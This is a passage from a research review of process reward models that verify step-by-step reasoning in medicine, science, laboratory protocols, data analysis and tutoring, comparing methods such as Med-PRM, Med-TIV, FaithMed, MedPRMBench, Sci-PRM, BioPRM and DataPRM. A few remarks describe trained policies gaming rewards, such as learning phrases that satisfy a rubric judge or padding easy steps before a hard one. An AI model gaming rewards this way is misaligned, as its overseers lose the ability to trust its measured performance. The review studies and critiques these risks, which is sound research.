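The paper's headline gain of up to 13.5 points is measured against a single answer, and most of it comes from voting. For example, the medical model Meerkat scored 66.7% on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. Majority voting raised that to 76.0%, and Med-PRM raised it to 80.4%. Larger models already scored much higher without a PRM, including OpenAI's o4-mini at 94.0%.

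Med-PRM did better on open-ended cases based on reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. With best-of-64, it diagnosed 57.5% of them correctly, compared with 49.2% for majority voting. The percentages are consistent with 120 cases, so the lead would be ten cases.

A version trained without retrieved documents beat the PRMs trained on rollout labels, and adding documents improved it further. The paper plots these results without giving exact figures, but some of the gain clearly comes from using a judge that is given the correct answer, with or without documents.

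### A verifier that searches while it judges

Med-PRM gets its documents before it starts judging, so they may not cover the claim that turns out to matter. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Med-TIV, a verifier that can search as often as it needs to. Each search returns three passages from a collection of about 24 million, drawn from research abstracts and textbooks.

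In one case, a man with bladder cancer had ringing in his ears after his first chemotherapy. The solution attributed this to taxanes, a family of cancer drugs that can damage hearing. Med-TIV identified cisplatin as the usual drug for this cancer, searched for its side effects and found hearing damage among them. It rejected the solution because the chosen answer described how taxanes work, while cisplatin works by linking strands of DNA.

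Med-TIV learned from Med-PRM's data, but the team discarded the step labels. For each solution, the verifier reasons, searches and gives one verdict, 1 for no errors or 0 for at least one. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

*reward = whether the verdict matches the label × format score*

The team trained only on solutions where repeated attempts earned different rewards.

This is outcome supervision for a model that checks reasoning, much like TIPS in the tool-use experiments. The verifier avoids learning from wrong step labels, but it gets no direct feedback on what to search for or which step is false. The labels also appear to depend on whether the final answer is right. If so, the teratoma solution would count as free of errors, and a verifier that flagged the invented blood test would lose its reward.

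The table shows accuracy when choosing among 32 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Med-PRM used the same document collection as Med-TIV. The average covers MedQA and three other benchmarks.

| Method | MedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 61.0 | 51.7 |
| Majority voting | 66.4 | – |
| MedS³ | 64.9 | 54.3 |
| Med-PRM | 70.0 | 56.7 |
| Med-TIV | 75.3 | 60.4 |

Med-TIV reached 72.1% on MedQA with only four solutions per question, more than Med-PRM reached with 32. Generating fewer solutions saves computation, but each verdict takes more computation because the verifier reasons and searches. The benefit also shrank with a better policy, and for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Med-TIV improved on majority voting by only 0.7 points.

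Search contributed less than the paper's title suggests. In a separate experiment with the small Qwen model, a verifier trained without search raised MedQA accuracy from 61.0% to 69.6%, and search added another 0.9 points. With a medical model, search added 1.0 point. These totals don't match the main results, so the set-up was probably different, but as with Med-PRM, documents helped and training the verifier helped much more.

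### Five questions about the use of evidence

Both projects check another model's solutions. *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the policy to use evidence properly. Each step is one turn, in which the model reasons and then either searches or answers. *FaithMed* scores each step on five dimensions taken from evidence-based medicine, the practice of basing clinical decisions on the best available research. The last two columns show the percentage scores of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after training.

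| Dimension | What it checks | Steps it applies to | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Is the clinical question clear? | The first step | 87.0 | 90.4 |
| Acquire | Does the search find relevant evidence? | Every search | 30.2 | 53.9 |
| Appraise | Does the model judge the evidence critically? | Steps after a search returns something | 26.1 | 48.5 |
| Apply | Does it fit the evidence to this patient? | Steps after a search returns something | 23.3 | 41.4 |
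| Assess | Does it review its reasoning and decision? | The final answer | 9.0 | 19.1 |

A step can fall under several dimensions. If the model reads some passages and then searches again, the judge scores that step on Acquire, Appraise and Apply.

Clinicians helped write 26 yes-or-no criteria for the rubric. The team tested them on 300 solutions, merged criteria that nearly always gave the same result, removed those that almost every solution met or failed, and rewrote those that seldom applied. After three rounds and a medical expert's final edits, 15 criteria remained.

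During training, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scores each step on the criteria that apply. The team combines the answers into one number and, as in DM-PRM, standardises it against steps taken in similar situations. The resulting step credit makes a small addition to the credit for the answer:

*total credit = credit for the final answer + 0.05 × step credit*

Suppose half the attempts at a question succeed. GRPO gives every step in a successful attempt a credit of 1, and a step whose rubric score is one standard deviation above the average gets 0.05 more. The rubric therefore has little influence when some attempts succeed and others fail. When they all succeed or all fail, all the credit comes from the rubric.

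### Accuracy and faithfulness after training

The table shows average accuracy on seven medical benchmarks. All the models could search, and the trained ones in this comparison were trained with reinforcement learning from the start.

| Training reward | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 52.5 |
| Final answer only | 41.0 | 56.5 |
| Answer and one rubric score per attempt | 41.5 | 56.8 |
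| Answer and a rubric score per step (FaithMed) | 47.8 | 61.2 |

FaithMed beat the outcome reward by 6.8 and 4.7 points, an average of 5.8. The paper's introduction gives 10.8, which its own results don't support. Giving the whole attempt a single rubric score hardly helped, so the results are unusually direct evidence for crediting individual steps.

The gains were uneven. More than half of the 4B model's advantage came from MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, where its accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5%. On one benchmark the model did worse than with the outcome reward. The advantage of step scores over the outcome reward also shrank to only 1.1 and 2.1 points when the models first learned to imitate solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, perhaps because imitation had already taught them some of the same habits.

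The rubric scores rose by 15.5 points on average, but this overstates how much more faithful the models became to the evidence. Training rewarded these same criteria, so a model could learn phrases that satisfy the judge. The comparison also lacks a model trained only on final answers, which may have improved too. Even after training, the model met fewer than half of the Apply criteria and a fifth of the Assess criteria.

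Fixed rules can replace the judge in the parts of medicine that have them, though most bedside decisions do not. *Beyond Outcome Verification* uses such rules for risk-of-bias assessment, the task of deciding whether a study's design could have distorted its results. Guidelines define the criteria and how to combine them, so a program can check each intermediate decision. Training this way gave a 6.5% higher F1 score than training with outcome rewards. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms.

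### Planting errors in sound reasoning

MedPRMBench tests whether a PRM can find a dangerous step, which better answers don't show. It has 6,500 medical questions, each with one correct solution and one containing planted errors. Experts wrote some of the correct solutions and models wrote the rest.

Zheng and colleagues first mapped how evidence led to each conclusion, marking prerequisites and safety checks. Language models then altered selected steps in one of 14 ways, such as changing a number, inventing a test result or deleting a safety check. A program compared the two versions to confirm which steps had changed, and 86 physicians from leading Chinese hospitals reviewed the results. The flawed solutions average about ten steps, three of them wrong.

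The team accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and dropped the 1,600 cases, about one in nine, without that support. This filter may have caught careless corrections, but it probably also removed cases where the physicians were right and the models were wrong.

The table shows how each model judged the steps of the flawed solutions. The overall score gives equal weight to recognising wrong steps and correct ones.

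| Model | Type | Overall score | Wrong steps caught (%) | Correct steps accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | General | 75.4 | 79.0 | 74.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | General | 73.7 | 82.5 | 69.1 |
| QwQ-32B | General | 39.0 | 85.7 | 15.9 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B | Medical | 57.9 | 39.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Mathematical PRM | 62.7 | 31.7 | 94.5 |
| Med-PRM | Medical PRM | 56.1 | 83.8 | 39.9 |
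| PRM trained on this benchmark | Medical PRM | 86.6 | 75.7 | 95.2 |

The mathematical PRM missed two-thirds of the wrong steps. Med-PRM caught most of them but also rejected 60% of the correct steps, perhaps because its judge's instructions were written for wrong solutions. Med-PRM was also trained to use retrieved documents, so its score may depend on whether this test provided any.

The last PRM had a large advantage over the rest because it learned from 6,870 other questions with errors planted in the same way. Without physician review of its training data, the share of wrong steps it caught fell by 6.6 points, and the share of flawless solutions in which it raised a false alarm rose from 2.1% to 5.6%.

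### The errors that are hardest to see

The trained PRM's results varied widely with the kind of error:

| Planted error | Example | Caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | Giving a dose in milligrams instead of micrograms | 97.5 |
| Ignored alternatives | Treating surgery as the only option for an early cancer | 96.8 |
| Invented information | Calling kidney function normal when nobody tested it | 86.4 |
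| Missing safety check | Giving strong anti-inflammatory painkillers to a patient on a blood thinner | 68.8 |
| Wrong medical fact | Using obsolete diagnostic criteria | 67.2 |
| Missing prerequisite | Ordering a scan with contrast dye without checking the kidneys | 53.4 |

The missing checks are among the most dangerous errors here, and the best PRM in the test failed to detect nearly a third of them. They are hard to catch because, unlike a wrong dose, a missing check leaves nothing in the text to flag, and every remaining sentence can be true.

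When Zheng and colleagues compared training sets of equal size, including solutions with missing safety checks increased detection of these omissions by 20.2 percentage points. False alarms on flawless solutions rose by 1.6 points, which seems a good trade if a doctor reviews the warnings.

Another experiment casts doubt on how well the PRM uses the patient's details. The team replaced every question with an unrelated one but left the reasoning unchanged. A careful reader would then reject many of the steps because they described the wrong patient, but the PRM kept the same verdict on 96.7% of steps. Even on steps with a missing safety check, where the patient's medicines and allergies matter most, it kept 92.7% of its verdicts.

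It may have learned what planted errors look like. A simple classifier that saw only the words of a single step, without the question, scored 67.6 on a matched sample. This score isn't directly comparable with those above, but it shows that wording alone can help identify planted errors. Mistakes that arise naturally may contain fewer such clues.

This PRM's skill at finding planted errors also helped it little in choosing answers. With 64 MedQA solutions from Llama 3.1 8B, weighted voting with this PRM beat majority voting by 1.0 point. Med-PRM gained 3.4 points with the same model, despite scoring much lower on MedPRMBench. Med-PRM had trained on thousands of MedQA questions with a judge that knew the answers, so it may simply be better at predicting which answer is right.

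### When guidelines change or doctors disagree

All these methods treat some written source as the standard, but medical standards change. One of FaithMed's showcase answers concerns a 12-year-old with leprosy and four skin patches. The model finds passages that recommend two drugs for patients with few patches and three for patients with more. It chooses two and rejects the third drug, clofazimine. This choice follows the passages, but they are out of date. Since 2018 the World Health Organization has recommended all three drugs for both groups, with a shorter course for the milder form.

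*C-MIG* (2026), another method for training diagnostic reasoning, argues for keeping medical knowledge in a collection that developers can update, instead of having a model learn it from a teacher. But updating the collection wouldn't correct the labels a PRM has already learned from, or the old exam answers that Med-PRM's judge has to follow even if a newer guideline contradicts them.

Guidelines can also conflict because the evidence supports several treatments, or because countries have different drugs and diseases. Med-TIV acknowledges that its collection may lack recent findings and regional guidelines. A verifier that retrieves one guideline could then reject a step that follows a different one. MedPRMBench partly guards against this by counting it as an error to dismiss a reasonable alternative.

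Doctors reading the same text don't always agree about whether a step is right. On 1,000 MedPRMBench cases, pairs of physicians working independently agreed on 84.7% of step labels, with a kappa of 0.69. Agreement was somewhat higher for the tool-use steps in AgentProcessBench. Some of the physicians' disagreement will be due to carelessness, but some must reflect real differences in practice, which a single label of right or wrong doesn't capture. The published data includes the physicians' first judgements, so researchers could train a PRM to predict how divided doctors would be.

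### From exam questions to patient care

Much of the work in a clinic is deciding what to ask, which test to order and whether it is safe to wait, while an exam question supplies the relevant findings and usually a short list of answers. AgentClinic, the source of Med-PRM's open-ended cases, normally simulates clinical work by making a model gather information in stages. Yun's team gave the model all the findings at once to save computation. They note that accuracy can fall sharply when models work through the same cases in stages, so Med-PRM's results provide little evidence about how well it would support those decisions.

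Clinical notes, the records doctors write about their patients, are closer to everyday work and have no answer key. For *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2025), clinicians helped define what counts as a step in a note and which realistic errors to insert. The resulting 8-billion-parameter PRM, based on a Llama model, distinguished reference notes from notes with errors 98.8% of the time, but it picked the physicians' preferred note only 56.2% of the time.

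The second task is harder because two notes can both be accurate while one is clearer or puts the key finding where the next doctor will see it. Labels for factual errors don't capture these differences. The PRM still did better on both tasks than the commercial models the team tested.

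## Verifying steps in scientific reasoning, protocols and data analysis

In medicine, a reasoning step is usually checked against a document. In science, there are more ways to check a step, and the right one depends on the kind of step.

| Kind of step | Example | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation | "Energy is conserved, so the stone lands at √(2gh)" | Algebra that doesn't follow, units that don't match, or a law used where it doesn't hold |
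| Laboratory instruction | "Spin the tube and keep the pellet" | A clash with the aim or with another instruction and, in the end, a failed experiment |
| Analysis action | Code that averages temperatures by month | A look at the data, which might show that −999 stands for a missing reading |

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) ranks the checks available to AI systems that do research. Formal proof checkers come first, followed by executable tests and physical experiments, and a model's opinion is in the lowest band. A PRM's score is a model's opinion, so its value depends on whether a stronger check is available and how long that check takes.

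### Marking a physics derivation

A program can check much of the algebra in a physics solution. In *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics* (2025), a grading model numbers the steps of a solution and writes code to repeat each calculation in SymPy, an algebra program. This catches a dropped factor of two, but not correct algebra applied to the wrong law. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (2026) addresses some uses of the wrong law by translating a model's reasoning into code and testing it against 147 templates for physical laws.

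*PhysScope* (2026) marks solutions more as an examiner would. Before seeing any answers, a judge model splits the reference solution into the physical law, the equations, the derivation and the final result. If the reference solution already assigns points, the judge keeps them. Otherwise, it weights all parts of the question equally, then divides each part's weight equally among its steps.

Suppose a stone falls from a 20-metre tower and the question asks for its speed at the ground, taking g as 10 m/s².

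| Component | Reference | A model's solution | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Energy is conserved | Same | 0.25 |
| Equations | mgh = ½mv² | Same | 0.25 |
| Derivation | v = √(2gh) | v = √(gh) | 0 |
| Result | 20 m/s | 14 m/s | 0 |

The solution gets 0.5, whereas outcome supervision would give it 0. A bare answer of 20 m/s would get only 0.25, because PhysScope gives no marks for working that isn't shown. *HiPhO* (2025) uses the official marking schemes of physics olympiads and takes the higher of a problem's step score and answer score, so it would presumably give the bare answer full marks.

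A fixed scheme can be unfair to a solution that takes a different route, such as one that uses the equation for constant acceleration and never mentions energy. *PhysElite* (2026) therefore grades the steps of the model's own derivation, giving 1 for a correct step, 0.5 for the right idea with a slip or a missing condition, and 0 for a wrong or irrelevant step. This approach relies more on the judge's discretion than a fixed scheme does.

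These three schemes score tests, whereas *Reason, Reward, Refine* (2026) uses a reference solution in training. A verifier finds the first incorrect step, and the reward is higher the later that step comes. A policy could perhaps exploit this by putting several easy steps before the hard one.

### Judging scientific code before it runs

Many scientific questions also require running a program or searching the literature. *Sci-PRM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) presents a PRM for steps with and without such tools. Its data consists of about 17,800 trajectories in biology, chemistry, physics and earth science. In each one, a model reasons, calls a tool, receives the real output and continues.

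A tool call first has to work. If the code crashes or runs for more than 300 seconds, or a search returns nothing, the step gets a 0. Calls that work then go through rollout labelling, as do steps of pure reasoning:

*step label = 1 if the share of continuations that reach the correct answer is at least γ, otherwise 0*

A judge model also checks whether the tool suited the question, whether its inputs were right and whether the reasoning used the output properly.

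The finished PRM scores a tool call using its code but not its result. Zhao and colleagues chose this because some scientific services take one to five minutes to reply, which is too slow for reinforcement learning. They tested general models the same way. The table gives percentages, and F1 here measures how well a judge identifies the correct steps.

| Judge | Accuracy, reasoning | Accuracy, tool calls | F1, reasoning | F1, tool calls |
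|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 60.8 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.8 | 51.4 | 76.9 | 49.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.8 | 65.3 | 78.6 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 75.3 | 69.6 | 82.9 | 53.4 |
| Sci-PRM | 75.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 56.2 |

GPT-5-Mini's F1 falls by almost 30 points on tool calls. Zhao's team attribute such drops to the specialised knowledge that scientific code requires. In one of their examples, a script that sends a protein sequence to an online service looks reasonable but crashes, because it puts the user's email address in the wrong place and expects structured data when the service replies in plain text. A judge could not learn the reply format from the question. Qwen3-VL-8B approved the script, while GPT-5-Mini and Sci-PRM rejected it.

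Most of the fall in F1, though, comes from the lower share of correct examples among tool calls. Only 27% of the tool calls in the test are correct, compared with 78% of the reasoning steps, so the F1 of random guessing also falls by 26 points. GPT-5-Mini's accuracy falls by less than six points. A judge that rejected every tool call would be right 73% of the time, more often than any judge in the table, but it would be useless for choosing between calls.

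Sci-PRM's lead over GPT-5-Mini is therefore small. Its gain over Qwen3-VL-8B, the model it started from, is about 20 points on tool calls. Sci-PRM judged 92% of physics tool calls correctly but only 56% of those in chemistry, and GPT-5-Mini scored about the same as Sci-PRM in each subject. The chemistry labels may partly explain the low score there, since those questions have four options and a continuation can reach the right one by chance even when the code is wrong.

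Running the code is still the better check when time allows. On tool calls about proteins, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 51% to 86% when it could execute the code, while Sci-PRM reached 76% without execution. Execution took 283 seconds on average, compared with less than one second for Sci-PRM. The case for a PRM is weaker for citations. Sci-PRM caught 88% of the false ones but accepted only 54% of the genuine ones. One false citation gave a paper on Antarctic winds the identifier of a study of water vapour, an error that anyone could find by looking up the identifier.

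### From step scores to better answers

To choose among several attempts, Zhao and colleagues add up the step scores and subtract a penalty for length:

*trajectory score = sum of step scores − λ × number of steps*

An extra step raises the total whenever its score is above λ, so if λ is too low, a long series of mediocre steps can outscore a short series of good ones. The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's scores when Sci-PRM chose its answers and when Sci-PRM served as the training reward.

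| Benchmark | One attempt | Majority of eight | Chosen by Sci-PRM | Trained with ORM | Trained with Sci-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSEarth (earth science) | 49.2 | 49.6 | 51.7 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| BioProBench (laboratory procedures) | 61.0 | 64.2 | 66.0 | 68.7 | 69.6 |
| ChemBench (chemistry) | 60.1 | 64.7 | 66.2 | 65.2 | 68.9 |
| Mol-Instructions (proteins) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 44.2 | 40.2 | 54.6 |

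Sci-PRM beat majority voting by about two points on each benchmark. In training, it beat the ORM by one to four points on three benchmarks and by 14 points on Mol-Instructions. Part of that 14-point lead may come from a poor baseline, because the ORM had learned from labels that required an exact match with the reference answer. Exact matching works for multiple choice, but a correct description of a protein will seldom match word for word.

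### Consistency in laboratory protocols

A laboratory instruction produces no output to inspect until someone carries it out, which may take days and use up scarce samples. *BioPRM* (Shao, Ling and colleagues, October 2026) checks the text instead. Its PRM receives the scientist's request and the whole protocol, with every step reduced to an action, its objects and its parameters. A step is consistent if it suits the request and fits the other steps.

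They distinguish four kinds of inconsistency. The object example below is theirs and the others are illustrations. The last column shows how well BioPRM detected and named each kind.

| Error | What is wrong | Example | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | The operation doesn't suit the procedure | Boiling a sample before counting the living cells | 84.6 |
| Object | The material doesn't suit the operation | Aligning a draft genome with itself instead of with the DNA readings | 71.9 |
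| Parameter | A value breaks a known condition | Running a 37 °C enzyme reaction at 95 °C | 66.1 |
| State | Something the step needs is missing | Washing a pellet that an earlier step threw away | 60.0 |

The reference protocols came from SciRecipe, an existing dataset, and from two websites where scientists publish their methods. Language models put the protocols into the standard format, altered some of the steps and labelled the changes. Two people with biological expertise independently reviewed every sample from the websites, but the SciRecipe samples had no further human review. Only the altered step gets an error label, even if it makes every later step wrong. In AgentProcessBench, by contrast, a mistake also counts against the steps that depend on it.

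BioPRM, which has 8 billion parameters, first learned to label steps, name errors and judge whole protocols. It then trained on pairs of protocols that differ in a single field of a single step:

*pair loss = log (1 + exp (error score of the original step − error score of the altered step))*

The loss is small when the altered step has a much higher error score than the original. This second stage raised F1 on steps only from 76.4 to 76.9. Access to the whole protocol helped more. A first-stage model without it scored 73.2, which makes sense because a later instruction can show that an earlier one was wrong.

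The test has 2,649 protocols of at most seven steps, and 11.5% of the steps are wrong.

| Judge | Wrong steps caught (%) | Correct steps flagged (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioPRM | 70.3 | 1.6 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 50.6 | 2.7 | 57.7 |
| GPT-6-luna | 56.6 | 8.4 | 47.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.6 | 10.6 | 43.5 |
| VersaPRM | 51.0 | 13.7 | 39.7 |
| Med-PRM, adapted | 38.1 | 19.8 | 26.2 |

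BioPRM clearly outperforms the general models, but it trained on more than 22,000 protocols built the same way as the test, while the general models received only a prompt. Like the PRM trained on planted medical errors, it may have learned to recognize artificial changes. Shao and colleagues have not yet tested it on naturally occurring mistakes or longer procedures.

Step labels added little to the ability to tell whether a protocol contains an error. BioPRM's average precision, which summarises performance over all possible thresholds, was 93.5%, compared with 91.8% for an ORM. The main benefit of BioPRM is that it also identifies the step that contains the error. It does this least well for state errors, catching only 49% of them, and a person reading step by step is also likely to miss these.

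### A consistent protocol can still fail

Shao's team say that BioPRM supports expert review and doesn't certify that an experiment will work. The instructions can all be consistent with each other even if the cells are contaminated, the antibody binds to the wrong protein or the hypothesis is false. The original protocols aren't guaranteed to work either, although training treats them as correct.

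Running the experiment is a stronger check on the whole protocol but a poor source of step labels, because a failure might be due to any of the steps, a bad batch of chemicals or the idea itself. Rollout labelling would mean repeating the rest of the experiment several times from each step, with fresh material each time.

Even a successful experiment needs interpretation. Ding and colleagues cite A-Lab, an automated laboratory that made dozens of inorganic compounds. Later scrutiny of how the lab had identified those compounds showed how much its success depended on reliable measurement.

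### Analysis errors that raise no exception

Data analysis is easier to check because most code runs quickly and leaves results to inspect. But code can run smoothly and still be wrong, as when it includes the −999s that mark missing values in an average. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, call these silent errors. In one of their examples, an agent has to map where proposed roads threaten a forest, and it reports that it has drawn a 5.5-kilometre risk zone around the roads and saved the map. The saved map doesn't show the zone, but an existing PRM marked the step correct.

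The same PRMs also tend to score exploratory steps too low. An agent that opens an unfamiliar file may guess that a column is called "dataset", get an error and then look up the real name. Qiu and colleagues collected steps like this from runs that ended with the right answer and found that existing PRMs often gave them very low scores. Sci-PRM's labelling rule would give them a 0 because the code crashed.

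Their own model, DataPRM, uses three scores:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The step is sound and advances the solution |
| 0.5 | The step fails in a way that the agent can learn from and correct |
| 0 | The step contains a basic flaw or invention that leads to a dead end |

DataPRM works much like the agent it checks. It reads the trajectory so far, including its own earlier verdicts, then writes code and runs it on the same files. To check the temperature averages, it could print the lowest value in the column and find −999. It can also query other models about a manual or an image, which could reveal that a map lacks its risk zone. It runs as many rounds as it needs, 2.6 on average, then gives a score and a reason.

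To train it, Qiu's team collected files for scientific data analysis from GitHub and had a large Qwen model attempt each task four times. They kept only the hard tasks, those on which the four answers were not all the same. DeepSeek-V3.2 then labelled the steps using examples that people had checked. In 100 spot checks, its labels agreed with human ones 86% of the time.

### Choosing and training data-analysis agents

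The table shows the percentage of tasks solved when each method chose among 16 attempts by Qwen3-235B. The evaluation used 78 data-analysis tasks from ScienceAgentBench, and the DABStep results are consistent with a total of 450 questions.

| Method | ScienceAgentBench | DABStep |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 23.1 | 38.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 as judge | 24.4 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3-235B judging itself | 24.4 | 39.8 |
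| GenPRM, 32B | 20.5 | 34.2 |
| DataPRM, 4B | 25.6 | 40.9 |

DataPRM beat majority voting by two tasks on the first benchmark and 13 on the second. The larger gains in the abstract, 7.2% and 11.3%, appear to be over the policy working without selection. DataPRM is impressive mainly for its small size, since Qwen3-235B has nearly 60 times as many parameters. None of the existing PRMs in the test, including several trained on mathematics, matched majority voting.

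Qiu and colleagues' comparison suggests that interaction with the environment has a modest benefit, although they conclude that it is critical. On DABStep, a version that only reasoned about the text solved 38.9% of questions. Letting it run code in the agent's environment raised this to 39.8% (four more questions), and adding the 0.5 score raised it to 40.9% (another five).

For reinforcement learning, they gave equal weight to the answer and the steps:

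*reward = 0.5 × final result + 0.5 × average step score*

The final result also replaces the score of the last step. In a four-step run whose first three steps score 0.5, 1 and 1, a right answer gives an average of 0.875 and a reward of about 0.94, while a wrong answer gives an average of 0.625 and a reward of about 0.31. Like SWE-TRACE's reward, this one ranks the failed runs but keeps them all below the successful ones.

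Trained this way, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 78.7% of DABench questions and 64.8% of TableBench questions correctly, more than the version trained on final results alone. The step scores also seem to have kept the model exploring. Its choices stayed more varied and its reward kept rising, whereas with final results alone the randomness of its choices fell sharply and the reward stopped rising after about 200 training steps. The chance of solving a task at least once in three attempts also rose with step scores, but not with final results alone.

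### Why one biology benchmark does not grade the steps

In longer research tasks, it may be unclear which steps to score. Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues (May 2026) faced this problem in *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* with 24 tasks on spatial data, which records where in a tissue each gene is active. The agent gets a scientific question and raw or nearly raw measurements, but no prescribed method. A program grades only the final conclusion, which the agent must state in a fixed vocabulary. The best systems passed 8 of 72 runs, though none used a current model.

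The team considered automatic checks on intermediate steps but decided against them, because specifying the steps could reveal the intended route or push the agent towards it. One task asks which gene programs mark the parts of a lung tumour most closely related to its distant metastases. The data includes inherited edits in the cells' DNA that can be used like a family tree, but agents often mistakenly match tumour regions by gene activity instead. Requiring a table of family distances would reveal which evidence to use, and choosing that evidence is much of the task. The check would also fail an agent that reached the same conclusion by another sound method.

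Diks and colleagues use rubrics to diagnose what went wrong after a run. The criteria cover "chokepoints", decisions that any sensible route should have to get right, such as choosing the correct comparison or avoiding a known trap. Four judge models scored 792 runs against these rubrics. Passing runs averaged 72% and failing runs averaged 46%, so many failures contained much sound work. In some, the agent did nearly all of the analysis and then picked the wrong final target. In others, it missed a silent error in the data, labels that the team had deliberately swapped.

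The rubrics could be useful as a training reward because 94% of runs earned at least some rubric credit, while only 6% passed. Among attempts at the same task, higher rubric scores were correlated with a higher pass rate (0.34). But differences in the middle of the range meant little, and the scores depended on which model did the work. Gemini 3.5 Flash tied for the most passes with an average rubric score of 46.5%, while GPT-5.4 averaged about 63% and passed half as often in the same set-up.

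The judges agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.93, but this is only weakly reassuring because all four came from OpenAI and Anthropic, as did the agents with the highest rubric scores. The judges may favor a style of analysis common to those companies' models, or Gemini may have found valid approaches that the rubrics overlooked. Diks's team say experts would need to read the runs to distinguish these explanations.

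## Judging steps when the final answer cannot be checked

Unlike the spatial biology tasks, a tutoring session produces no conclusion that a program can grade, and two good tutors may say quite different things to the same student.

Suppose a student learning Python writes `if time_left = 30:` and gets an error, because comparing two values takes a double equals sign. Each message from the student's tutor is a step, and it can be called correct on at least four grounds: it is true, a source supports it, it follows an accepted procedure, or the student is likely to approve of it. The procedure in this table is the Socratic method, in which the tutor asks questions and the student works out the answer.

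| Tutor's message | True | Has a source | Follows procedure | Wins approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Use `==`. Here's the whole program, corrected." | Yes | Yes | No, the student has nothing left to do | Probably |
| "What does a single `=` do in Python?" | Makes no claim | – | Yes | Not if the student is in a hurry |
| "Now add the line `print "Almost done"`." | No, current Python needs brackets | Yes, an old textbook | Yes, it sets a small task | Until the line fails |
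| "Perfect, well done!" | No | No | No | Probably |

A developer has to choose which columns count before labelling anything, and more computation can't make that choice.

### Predicting a judge's approval

In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained PRMs for tasks with and without answer keys, using a method they first released in October 2025. One of their targets was how engaging a mathematics solution is to read. People labelled 200 solutions as engaging or not, and the team used these labels to calibrate a judge model, which matched 75.8% of them. Half of the solutions came from a prompt asking for intuitive explanations and half from one asking for terse notation, so the contrast between engaging and unengaging solutions was probably sharper than usual.

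To label a step, a model finishes the solution several times and the judge rates each finished version:

*step label = 1 if (continuations judged good ÷ continuations sampled) is more than ½, otherwise 0*

Suppose a solution opens by comparing fractions to slices of pizza, and a model continues it five times. The opening gets a 1 if the judge finds three of the five results engaging (a share of 0.6), but a 0 if it finds only two engaging (0.4). The team sampled eight continuations, so a step needed at least five good ones to get a 1.

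This is rollout labelling with a judge in place of the answer key. The label measures the chance that the finished work will satisfy the judge, so a dull step can get a 1 if the model's later steps tend to be livelier. The vote cancels some of the judge's mistakes. If all five results were engaging and the judge had an independent 75.8% chance of recognising each, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. But a judge that mistakes any everyday example for a good explanation could make that mistake on all five results.

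The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 11,800 of these labels. They then had a policy propose five versions of each next step and kept the one the PRM scored highest. The table shows the percentage of solutions or tutoring replies that met each standard.

| Guidance | Maths, correct | Maths, engaging | Tutoring, accurate | Tutoring, engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 51.3 | 64.0 | 33.8 |
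| Accuracy PRM | 76.3 | 47.2 | 71.3 | 26.6 |
| Engagement PRM | 70.1 | 71.9 | 65.1 | 46.6 |

Each PRM improved what it measured, but the accuracy PRMs made the work less engaging. Prompting the policy for intuitive explanations and relatable examples, without a PRM, raised engagement in mathematics to 70.1%, though the judge's instructions define "engaging" in almost the same words as that prompt. Adding the engagement PRM to the prompt raised the score to 90.3%.

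Shen's team also trained policies, and engagement in mathematics rose from 50.1% to 87.3%. The judge produced the training data by comparing whole solutions, so the gain is not evidence for or against step labels.

### Labelling a tutor without continuing the lesson

Continuing a tutoring session would require a real student to reply, so for tutoring, Shen and colleagues drop the continuations and have the judge, GPT-4o, label each message based on the conversation so far. This takes less computation, but there is no vote to correct a mistaken label.

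The engagement judge was calibrated against surveys in which students rated how much the sessions had helped them understand. It matched 80% of the 80 ratings used to adjust it and 66% of 80 other ratings. A PRM trained on the judge's labels reached 81% accuracy, apparently measured against those labels rather than the students' ratings. If the PRM's errors were independent of the judge's, the PRM would agree with the students only about 60% of the time.

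The survey and the judge also measure different things. Students rated a whole session, which is an outcome label. The judge must decide whether the latest message gives the student a concrete programming task to do now, which is closer to a procedure label. "Accurate" also means more than true, because the accuracy judge has to reject praise and invitations to share thoughts, which set no checkable target. The tests used a simulated student and a trained PRM to score the replies, so they don't show whether anyone learned more Python.

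### Agreement in place of an answer key

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) labels solution steps by majority vote, without an answer key. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model checks each solution 16 times, and each step gets the label that most of the checks give it. The team then trains a smaller PRM on one written check per solution that matches the majority on every step.

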